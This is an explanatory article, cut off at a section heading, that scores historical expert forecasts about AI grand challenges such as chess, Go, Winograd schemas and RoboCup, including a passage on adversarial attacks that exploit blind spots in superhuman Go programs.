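# How well experts' named grand challenges have tracked AI progress

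## What a grand challenge is and how to score a forecast about one

A grand challenge in artificial intelligence (AI) is a task that researchers publicly name as a hard, worthwhile test of the field's progress. For about forty years, the best-known one was building a machine that could beat the world chess champion. Others include playing the board game Go well, working out what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence, describing photographs in words, predicting the shape of a protein, translating as well as a person does, and driving a car. Some researchers also predicted when machines would succeed. Machines have now done many of these tasks, so anyone can compare those predictions with the actual dates.

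People use the phrase "grand challenge" loosely. In the slides for his talk *Grand Challenges of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Raj Reddy, who set one of the best-known lists of challenges, defined a grand challenge as a difficult, goal-directed research effort "with distinct metrics". In RoboCup's *Objective*, the organisers of the yearly robot soccer competition keep the term "grand challenge project" for goals with a large social and economic effect, and class robot soccer as a "landmark project" because it would have little such effect. A few lines later, they call the same soccer goal one of the grand challenges of robotics and AI. The broad definition above covers both uses.

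A milestone is any stated AI achievement whose date someone could forecast, whether or not anybody called it a grand challenge. A benchmark is a fixed, numerically scored test that many systems can take, so progress can be plotted as a curve. Chess was both a challenge and a benchmark, with programs' ratings rising from roughly 1400 in 1970 to almost 4000 today, according to the software company ChessBase. An insider is someone who was doing research on the task, or on the methods used for it, when the forecast was made. A task is AI-complete if it needs human-level general intelligence, so that a machine able to do it could do more or less everything else too. Insiders have believed this of several tasks that turned out not to need general intelligence.

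### Why fields name challenges

Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, compares challenges to compasses that help researchers, especially young ones, decide what to work on. Challenges also attract competitors, prize money and good press, which helps win public support for the field. Reddy emphasizes prizes. Unlike a grant, which goes to a team the funder expects to succeed, a prize goes to whoever succeeds, so the sponsor doesn't have to guess which method will work, and outsiders can enter. A challenge can also serve as a public test. RoboCup attributes much of computer chess's success as a research problem to its ratings, which showed everyone how strong a program was.

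These motives affect how much a challenge's date is worth as a forecast. RoboCup's organisers want a goal that requires a series of breakthroughs and excites the public, which is not how one would make a neutral estimate. They base their target date, the middle of the 21st century, on an analogy. They count fifty years from the Wright brothers to the Moon landing (it was actually 66) and fifty from the first digital computers to a chess machine that beat the champion, so they suggest soccer might also take fifty.

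Still, lists of this sort have one great merit, which is that their makers published them before anyone knew how the items would turn out. The list in Reddy (1988), in *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, comes from a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Mani counts six explicit challenges in it:

- a world-champion chess machine
- a mathematical discovery
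- a translating telephone
- an accident-avoiding car
- self-organising systems, for instance a machine that reads a first-year physics textbook and then answers questions on it
- self-replicating systems, for instance a small kit of tools that builds a whole factory in space out of local materials

Mani says the list had a thirty-year horizon, which ended in 2018. In 2021, he rated chess as completed, the telephone as mostly done and the car as more than halfway there. He saw moderate progress on self-organising systems and very little on self-replicating ones. He found only minor discoveries in mathematics, but AI systems have since made more than minor ones.

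RoboCup's only grand challenge is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the most recent World Cup winner under the official rules by 2050. Kitano, Asada and colleagues (1997), in *RoboCup*, set up the competition as a common problem on which research groups could compare methods. AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) repeats the goal and reports changes to the leagues meant to bring it closer. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two teams of real humanoid robots played eleven against eleven for the first time, with one German side beating another 4–0. The robots were small and wobbly, and they are still very far from matching human champions.

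A third list, Mani's challenges for the 2020s, will soon reach its deadline. It includes a nursing home where robots and smart devices provide ninety percent of the care, a machine that successfully argues a case before a judge, and a machine that wins the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest several times and can explain the jokes.

### What a forecaster of AI risk wants from the record

People who study the dangers of AI try to estimate an AI risk timeline, a probability distribution over when AI could become able to cause catastrophic harm. Because nobody can measure that date directly, forecasters rely on the judgement of the people who build AI, so they need to know how accurate that judgement has been.

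Luke Muehlhauser, working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on AI risk, checked the original predictions behind the view that AI has a history of hype and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016) found that over-optimism peaked from 1956 to 1973, though not every early researcher shared in it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility at all, partly because they remembered the earlier embarrassment. It could therefore easily be a mistake to discount forecasts from the 1990s because those from the 1960s were too optimistic.

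"Were the experts right?" also runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One kind of error is a timing error, a mistake about when a task would be done. The forecaster overestimated the task's difficulty if it was done sooner than forecast, and underestimated it if it took longer.

Another way to score a forecast is to check whether the tasks that looked easier were achieved before those that looked harder. If a field is late by the same factor on everything, multiplying by that factor corrects its forecasts, but no single correction can fix a wrong order. RoboCup's founders put soccer after chess because a soccer player must act in real time, in a changing scene, on incomplete information from noisy sensors, while a chess player faces none of this. The order still holds twenty-nine years later, although the founders had the advantage of naming soccer just as computers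 were mastering chess.

The last kind of error, a meaning error, is a mistake about what doing the task would show, such as assuming that it requires common sense. A forecaster can get the date exactly right and still be badly wrong about meaning. For a risk timeline, this may matter more than an error about the date, because people track milestones to infer what else machines can do.

### A scoring procedure

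The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the challenges by a rule that makes no use of how they turned out, such as "every item on Reddy's 1988 list".
2. Record who made the forecast, on what date, in what words and with what probability, from the original wherever it survives.
3. Fix the resolution, meaning the ruling that someone has met the challenge, together with its date and the criterion used.
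4. Compute the error factor.
5. Judge the meaning separately, by writing down what people said a solution would show and comparing that with what it did show.

The error factor is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, both counted from the day of the forecast:

error factor = (date done − date of forecast) ÷ (date predicted − date of forecast)

An exact forecast scores 1. A score of 0.5 means the task took half as long as the forecaster expected, and a score of 2 means it took twice as long. A ratio is more informative than the error in years, because a three-year miss is large on a five-year forecast and small on a fifty-year one.

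Where the forecaster gave a probability that something would happen by a deadline, the Brier score is the right tool. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take someone who twice says "90%" and is right once:

- Said 90%, and it happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Said 90%, and it did not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

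The average is 0.41. A perfect score is zero, and always saying 50% scores 0.25, so one confident mistake has given this forecaster a worse score than saying 50% every time. Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities, so the Brier score can be used mostly for modern surveys and tournaments.

### Chess, from 1957 to 1997

Chess qualifies under the rule about lists because Reddy named it in 1988, and it had been a declared goal long before that. The widely quoted forecast comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, insiders who, with J. C. Shaw, had written a program that proved mathematical theorems. The forecast appears in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which Simon delivered as a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957.

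Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions. Within ten years, a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. The speakers admitted that existing programs handled only "the rudiments of chess", and they gave no probabilities. A scorer could assume the speakers were 90% confident and give the chess prediction a Brier score of 0.81, but would be inventing the 90%.

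Whether and when the chess challenge was met is less clear than it looks. On 10 February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch, which ended on 11 May 1997, by 3½ to 2½. Scientific American noted twenty years later that no machine had previously won a six-game match against a reigning champion. Neither match was for the title. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, argued that the prize was still unclaimed because IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov, and it would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a championship cycle. Reddy later misremembered the details, and the abstract of a 2019 lecture, *Grand Challenges in AI*, says the challenge was settled in 1996 by a victory over "Boris Kasparov".

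The 1997 match is the sensible criterion, since one blunder can decide a single game. Dividing the 39.5 years from November 1957 to May 1997 by the forecast's ten years gives an error factor of 3.95, or about 4. Counting to the single game of 1996 instead would give 3.8, so the choice of criterion hardly matters here. Both figures understate the error, because "within ten years" is a deadline and Simon and Newell presumably thought the win might come sooner.

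All four predictions had the same deadline, so they don't imply an order that could be tested. Sullivan reviewed them in October 1997 in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, and counted a computer's 1996 proof of the Robbins theorem, a problem from the 1930s, towards the mathematical prediction. If that proof was important enough to qualify, the mathematics and chess predictions came true about a year apart, both some thirty years late.

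When a philosopher asked Simon for the source of his chess prediction in order to cite it, Simon supplied the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). His view has some merit if the claim was only that machines would eventually succeed, which many people denied. But the prediction also set a time limit, and forecasters who score their own predictions after the event can leave that out.

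A grand challenge can also come with a claim about what meeting it would mean. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck write that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s explicitly believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". The researchers expected to isolate the principles behind all intelligence in chess and then apply them to other fields.

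*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), published three months after the match, contains two views of what had happened. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan saw "brute calculating ability", some 200 million positions a second, in a machine that was otherwise "quite dumb". Simon and Toshinori Munakata disagreed. Deep Blue had doubled its speed since 1996, but every extra ply (one move by one side) multiplies the positions to search by four or five, so the doubling added only a fraction of a ply to the search. The improvement that the grandmasters noticed must have come mostly from better chess knowledge, such as valuing a bishop differently under different arrangements of pawns.

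That is a good argument about Deep Blue, but it does not vindicate the old promise, because Deep Blue's knowledge was limited to chess. Simon and Munakata themselves placed grandmaster chess near the top of the "moderately difficult" tasks, below the "very difficult" ones, and wrote that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday environments. The insiders of 1957 were wrong about the timing by a factor of four and entirely wrong about what the achievement would mean.

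### A bet that came out right, and a poll

Chess also produced a well-known correct forecast. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of the wager. The Chessprogramming wiki adds that two more researchers, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, later joined McCarthy's side. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* records that Levy beat the mainframe program Chess 4.7 by 4½–1½ in Toronto in 1978.

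Levy's forecast, "not before August 1978", was a bound, so it can be scored only as right or wrong, and it was right. McCarthy's claim has an error factor of 2.1, because a program called Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in 1989, after 21 years instead of ten. Levy forecast better than the insiders. He had a computing degree, but his main qualification was that he played chess very well.

Levy was not a reliably good forecaster. In the mid-1970s he told the computer scientist Ken Thompson that computers would never manage even simple endgames, giving rook and pawn against rook as an example. Thompson soon worked out that a machine could look up the answer in a complete table of positions, and he spent about ten years building such tables. Before the 1996 match, Levy was ready to stake his life on Kasparov being able to win 6–0.

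The best snapshot of informed opinion close to the event survives in a Usenet discussion, Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*. Whitley had a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn to hand and passed on its poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship. The mean answer was 2005 and the median, by Whitley's eye, about 2000. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer who had said 2000 in that poll, then joined the thread and moved his date back to 2010–2020. Together with a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, which Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported, these give a run of forecasts on one task:

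| Forecaster | Year made | Predicted | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | 3.9 |
| Levy, extending a graph of program ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 1.4 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, builder of Deep Thought | 1989 | 1994 | 1.6 |
| Median of the 43 | 1989 | about 2000 | 0.7 |
| Mean of the 43 | 1989 | 2005 | 0.5 |
| Levy, in the same poll | 1989 | 2014 | 0.3 |
| Jim Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | 1.8 |
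| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | about 0.2 |

In 1957 insiders greatly underestimated how hard chess would be, but by 1989 the median forecast in a well-informed group slightly overestimated it. Levy's straight-line extrapolation on a graph was more accurate than his own forecast. Hyatt's forecast is the most instructive because his reasons were good. His program could not tell when an isolated passed pawn was a winning asset and when it was a burden, and he argued that search was already deep enough and chess knowledge was the bottleneck. He was wrong about how long it would take someone else to supply that knowledge, but if Simon and Munakata were right about Deep Blue, he had correctly identified what was missing.

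None of this shows how often insiders err in general, which takes a count over many tasks.

### Traps

People remember failed forecasts better than successful ones. Accounts of early AI often repeat Simon's ten-year forecast, but hardly anyone remembers Steven Edwards, a contributor to that Usenet thread, who bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990 and won with about a year to spare. (He then went double or nothing on a computer world champion by the end of 1995, and missed by less than a year and a half.) Some famous misses are also doubtful as evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found the article full of errors, including a reference to "Ronald" Turing. Other misses came from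 people outside the research. When a reporter asked Kasparov in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way" (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Deep Thought did it that same year. Kasparov knew chess better than anyone, but he was not building the machines. People selected quotations like these because they were embarrassing, and the remedy is to score whole lists of forecasts.

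Unsolved challenges have no final error factor, but leaving them out distorts the result. Suppose researchers forecast that ten tasks will each take twenty years, and a scorer checks after exactly twenty years. Every solved task will have a factor of 1 or less. If the scorer counts only those, the experts will look consistently pessimistic, no matter how many tasks remain unsolved. A scorer can still give an open challenge a minimum factor. Nobody has built Reddy's self-replicating factory in the 38 years since the address appeared, so if the list's thirty years counts as a forecast, the minimum is already about 1.3 and still rising. RoboCup's goal can't be scored before 2050 unless the robots win early.

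A claim that a task is hard can't be scored as a forecast unless it includes a date. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* mentions a 1984 panel of experts who could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, which can't be scored either. An answer of "never" can be scored because events can refute it, and one of the 43 people in the 1989 poll gave that answer. Whitley's mean of 2005 includes only the answers that gave a year, so it leaves out the person who was most wrong. A range can be as uninformative as no date. For example, McCarthy said in 1977 that the breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years".

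A task can become feasible, meaning that a capable team with enough money could do it, before any team has done it. McCarthy spoke in 1968 of a program that *could* beat Levy, and the 2016 survey of AI researchers asked when tasks would become feasible, but the events that scorers can date are nearly always actual achievements. The delay between feasibility and achievement depends on money and willingness as much as on science. IBM took up the chess project in 1989 for the recognition that a win would bring. In 1993 a Usenet poster correctly guessed that a computer would take a game off the champion in 1996. The poster also guessed that a computer would never win a match, because no champion would agree to a match once the machines were obviously getting stronger, but Kasparov did agree. RoboCup will need a whole World Cup team to agree to play, and a ruling on what size and shape of robot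 may take the field. If a forecast doesn't make clear which of the two dates was meant, it is safest to compute the factor for both.

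## Go: forecasts before 2016 and the result

As soon as Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, critics said that chess had been fairly easy to crack and that the true test would be beating a human champion at Go, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. People thought Go, a Chinese board game, took intuition. The World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) reports that in January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, called Go "the grand challenge, or holy grail if you like". He had a reason to stress the difficulty, since he was announcing a program that had already beaten a professional, but Go's reputation as the next test goes back at least to 1997.

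### Why the chess recipe failed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that Go would be harder to program than chess, because its principles are "more qualitative and mysterious". Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes the passage, in which Good adds that a programmer would have to formalise those principles or else "design a learning program", the method that eventually worked. He gave no date, so his forecast can be scored only on the order, chess before Go, which was right.

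A chess program looks ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. Both steps work poorly in Go. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives the number of possible moves per turn as roughly 40 in chess and more than 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore involves about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

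Scoring the positions is the worse problem. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a decent first estimate, but a Go stone's value depends mostly on whether its group will survive. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that settling the fate of one group could mean searching between a thousand and a million positions. A typical game can easily have more than ten such groups on the board at once, each affecting its neighbours.

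Go players even out a game by giving the weaker side extra stones at the start, so the size of this handicap roughly measures the gap in skill. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, strong players in 1998 could give programs 25 to 30 stones. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a game from August 1998 in which The Many Faces of Go, then a top program, started with 29.

### Monte Carlo tree search

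The climb began when programmers stopped trying to score positions at all. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, judges a move by playing out random games from it. In its simplest form, the program needs only the rules. It repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

1. Go down the tree of moves examined so far, favouring moves that have done well and moves that it has hardly tried.
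2. From the position at the end of that path, play random legal moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. Add the win or loss to the record of every position along the path, and discard the rest of the random game.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

The random games are played very badly, but a position from which random play wins 73% of the time is probably better than one from which it wins 54%. The program then plays the move with the most wins, even if another move has a higher win percentage, because seven wins out of ten is weaker evidence than 65,000 out of 100,000.

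Go programs improved quickly. In August 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat the leading professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. In March 2012 a program called Zen beat a top professional on the full board with a four-stone handicap. In July 2014 Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had developed Fuego, still cited a four-stone win and wrote that progress had slowed. They believed programs would "eventually" match the best humans but gave no date, so their forecast can't be scored.

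### The dated forecasts

In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who liked playing Go, made a forecast that people often quote as proof that the experts were hopelessly wrong about the game. He told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". George Johnson, who wrote that article, contacted him again in 2016 for a piece that the Deccan Herald reprinted, and Hut replied, "I was way off, clearly". Hut wasn't working on Go programs or the methods behind them, so his forecast isn't an insider's, even if Johnson is right that it was the prevailing wisdom.

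People who worked on Go programs were more optimistic. Also in 1997, Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach the amateur rank of 1-dan. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about that level, suspected that they would be less optimistic with money at stake. Computer-go.info preserves his offer to bet that he wouldn't "be beaten in a 10 game match before the year 2011". Cook took the bet for $1000. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* records that Tromp beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010. He then lost a rematch against Zen, which the American Go E-Journal had announced for January 2012. Tromp's forecast, like Levy's on chess, only gave an earliest date, and it was correct. Cook was wrong by only about a year.

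In October 2007, Hsu forecast that a world-champion-level machine could be built within ten years. In May 2014, *Wired* asked Coulom when a machine would beat a top professional without a handicap. He said "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions.

| Forecaster | Year made | Predicted | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut (not an insider) | 1997 | 2097 or later | 0.2 at most |
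| Cook, betting against Tromp | 1997 | a program beats Tromp by the end of 2010 | 1.1 |
| Hsu | 2007 | by 2017 | 0.8 |
| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | 0.2 |

All of these factors except Cook's use March 2016 as the end date, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. A stricter test would use May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Hsu's factor would then be 1.0 and Coulom's 0.3.

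Coulom's factor is as bad as Hut's, although he had built one of the best Go programs in the world and the win was less than two years away. Google's announcement of its program, *AlphaGo* (2016), reports that experts had expected the win to take at least another ten years. Google had a motive to quote the gloomiest forecasts when announcing a success, but Coulom's answer shows that the claim had some basis.

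Some of the pessimism about Go may have been a reaction to earlier overoptimism about chess. In June 2012, at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary attended by eminent computer scientists, a moderator asked for a show of hands on when computers would win at Go. Ken Thompson answered first, recalling how overoptimistic his colleagues had been about chess around 1980. When the moderator got down to "less than ten years", only one man defended that answer, and the audience laughed. The poll was ambiguous, because some people probably took "ten years" to mean "within ten years", and most of those present were not Go researchers. Still, the audience as a whole was too pessimistic.

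Forecasters did better once they had seen AlphaGo play. On the eve of the match with Lee, forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open put its chances of winning at 64% and 65%, for Brier scores of about 0.13 and 0.12.

### What AlphaGo added to the search

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1, losing only the fourth game. The program still used Monte Carlo tree search, but DeepMind had added two neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings.

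DeepMind trained AlphaGo's neural networks in three stages. It first trained a "policy network" on some 30 million positions from human games, until the network could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. It then had versions of this network play each other, and adjusted the network to favour moves that led to wins. Finally, it used positions from such games to train a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position.

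During a game, the policy network changed the first of the four search steps by making the program spend most of its time on the few moves a strong player might consider, so the 250 possibilities mattered much less. The value network changed the second step. AlphaGo averaged the network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. This gave it a usable score for an unfinished position, which Go programmers had always lacked.

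Hsu got the date nearly right, but largely for the wrong reasons. He expected to win with Deep Blue's methods on hardware about a million times as fast, searching 100 trillion positions a second. Against Fan, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. A scorer who looked only at error factors would therefore trust Hsu's reasoning too much.

The Alberta group understood the existing method far better but did not predict the next advance. Its members advised programmers to "skip the evaluation process entirely" and expected to reach the top by adding "a dash of knowledge" to random play. Fifteen months later, AlphaGo beat a professional by learning to evaluate positions.

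### Would a trend line have done better?

Between August 1998 and March 2012, the handicap programs needed against strong players fell from about 29 stones to four, or 1.8 stones a year. Extending that trend from 2012 puts parity in mid-2014, for an error factor of 1.8. A more cautious reading of the ratings, in which programs had gained about one stone a year, puts parity in March 2016, which matches the actual date.

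Someone extrapolating in July 2014, when the gap was apparently still four stones, would have forecast late 2016 at the faster rate and mid-2018 at the slower one. Those forecasts have error factors of about 0.8 and 0.4, compared with 0.2 for Coulom's forecast from almost the same time. Straight-line extrapolation would therefore have been more accurate than one of the best-informed people in the field, as it was when Levy graphed chess ratings.

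The comparison makes the handicap trend look more reliable than it was, though. A 29-stone handicap is so large that nobody knows how it compares with the last few stones, and it is easy to pick a good trend after the event. The trend also described programs like Zen, which was mainly one person's work and might well have needed until 2018 by itself. AlphaGo arrived sooner because a large company put a big team and a great deal of computing power behind a new method, which nobody could have predicted from the handicap record. Still, the trend showed by 2012 that only a few stones remained, which should have made "decades" an implausible answer.

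### What a win was supposed to show

Johnson wrote in 1997 that defeating a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016, with the champion defeated, he wrote that this no longer seemed so true. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that AlphaGo recognised only patterns on Go boards and couldn't carry them over even to a similar game with different rules. It also needed millions of examples where a person seems to need a few. (The second gap became a milestone of its own in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.)

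Mitchell was right about the program, but the method was more general. In 2017 DeepMind used a single learning procedure to master Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from only the rules, though it still had to train a separate network for each game.

Johnson was clearly wrong about what a win at Go would mean, but he was a journalist, and people in the field had claimed less. David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, predicted in 2002 that a strong Go program would teach "more about making computers think like people" than a strong chess program, according to The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002). His prediction has held up fairly well, since AlphaGo learned to recognise patterns and Deep Blue did not. Schaeffer and colleagues were more sceptical. They called programs that play a single game "idiot savants" and thought the real goal was a machine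 that could learn any game. The young researchers of the 1950s had hoped to find the core of human intellect in chess. Go programmers expected little from a victory by comparison, and their big mistake was about when it would happen.

### Blind spots

Almost everyone, including insiders, assumed that a program far better than any human would at least be reliable at Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human.

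The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo mostly by steering the game towards one unusual situation, in which KataGo lets it capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. Other top programs have the same weakness, and human experts have learned to exploit it without a computer's help. Extra search makes the attack less effective, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

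In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan and colleagues (2022) raised a strong early objection. They noted that the first version of the attack depended on a scoring rule for computer Go that counts doomed stones as if they were alive, and that KataGo would have won under normal scoring. The later ring attack doesn't rely on that rule. Lan's group had also found weaknesses in Go programs with a different method. In at least 58% of the games it selected, it could construct positions where ordinary players did better than the best programs. But the method adds stray moves to a position, and as Wang and colleagues replied, a real opponent couldn't force those moves.

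Repairs have proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** The defended KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won up to 92% of games.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at a moderate search depth and only 4% at a greater one.
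- **A different type of neural network.** It had the same weakness.

The most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that trains only against itself rarely encounters situations it would not create itself, so a mistake can go uncorrected for millions of games.

Even in normal play, the best human may be closer to the machines than most people thought. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo but won the match 2–1, with a large two-stone handicap in his favor. His win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. KataGo had been beating professionals heavily at that handicap, and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites a Korean report that people in the Go world would have counted even one win as a success. KataGo had 20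 seconds a move, and Shin had five hours for the game. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and holding territory, apparently without using any of KataGo's known blind spots.

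## Winograd schemas: the common-sense test solved in 2019

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing whether programs could work out what a pronoun refers to. Nearly everyone does this without effort, whereas few people play chess or Go well. He called the test the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis, and argued that a program could pass only by having common sense. Programs more or less passed in 2019, and the people who had set the test concluded that this argument was wrong.

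### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this one, from Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second it means the suitcase, although only one word has changed. Anyone who knows how things fit into containers gets the answer at once, usually without noticing that "it" was ambiguous. A program is given one of the two sentences and has to choose which noun "it" refers to.

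Levesque wanted to replace the Turing Test, in which a machine passes by convincing a judge in a typed conversation that it is human. That test rewards lying, since a machine asked how tall it is has to invent an answer. It also rewards evasion. Programs in the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the test, relied largely on jokes, puns and changes of subject to get through their five-minute conversations. A Winograd schema prevents both because the machine can only choose between two nouns, and no expert is needed to judge the answer.

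A good schema has to meet six conditions, which Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, set out in a history of the test partly written by its organisers:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
4. The question can't be answered just from what a word can apply to. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]" fails, because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic.
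5. Word association doesn't give the answer away. A racecar that zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast is a bad example, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. A delivery truck would be better.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily.

The examiners then pick one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" both times, which is right for "too small" and wrong for "too big", so it has exactly a 50% chance of being correct. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that changes, such as always choosing the subject of the sentence, because it gives the same answer to both sentences when the correct answers differ.

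Random choice doesn't stop tricks that use the changed word, so that was left to the ban on word association, which didn't stop all of them. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that simple word statistics solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard test set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. A program can solve this by associating roofs with "repaired" and fallen trees with "removed", without understanding the accident. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed on the rest would score only about 57%, so this flaw can't explain the 2019 scores.

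Schemas were harder to write than the organisers had expected. Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, spending an hour a day and producing about three schemas in that time. Many promising ideas failed. For example, "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]" was dropped because people talk about foolish mistakes much more than about foolish books. The public collection has only 150 schemas, which is enough to distinguish a guessing program from a person, who gets about 95% right, but far too few to cover everyday knowledge.

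### From a pronoun to common sense

Levesque and his co-authors argued roughly as follows:

- People resolve these pronouns by using knowledge that the sentence doesn't state.
- The words alone give no usable clue, even to a program with statistics on a huge amount of text.
- A program that answers as well as people do must therefore have the same knowledge and be able to use it.
- The schemas draw on so many kinds of knowledge that such a program would have a good deal of common sense in general.

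Levesque and colleagues supported the first two steps with Winograd's original example, in which city councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. The researchers thought it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer from one group to the other. They wrote that "using what we know is the only explanation that makes sense" for people's ability to answer. They called the test "Google-proof", but only as long as nobody had posted the answers online.

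The last step relied on the variety of the schemas. In one, a sack of potatoes is above or below a bag of flour, and working out which has to be moved first takes knowledge of how stacks work. In another, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie now acts as though it never happened, and "he" is hurt or ungrateful. Working out who "he" is takes some knowledge of gratitude and of what college costs. Kocijan and colleagues recall believing that a program with all this knowledge would know even more and would have a way to learn the rest, and they had come close to calling the task AI-complete.

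Nobody gave a date for any of these claims. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers' web page by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, only calls the test "far beyond the current state of the art". We can therefore check only the argument about meaning.

### From guessing to 90%

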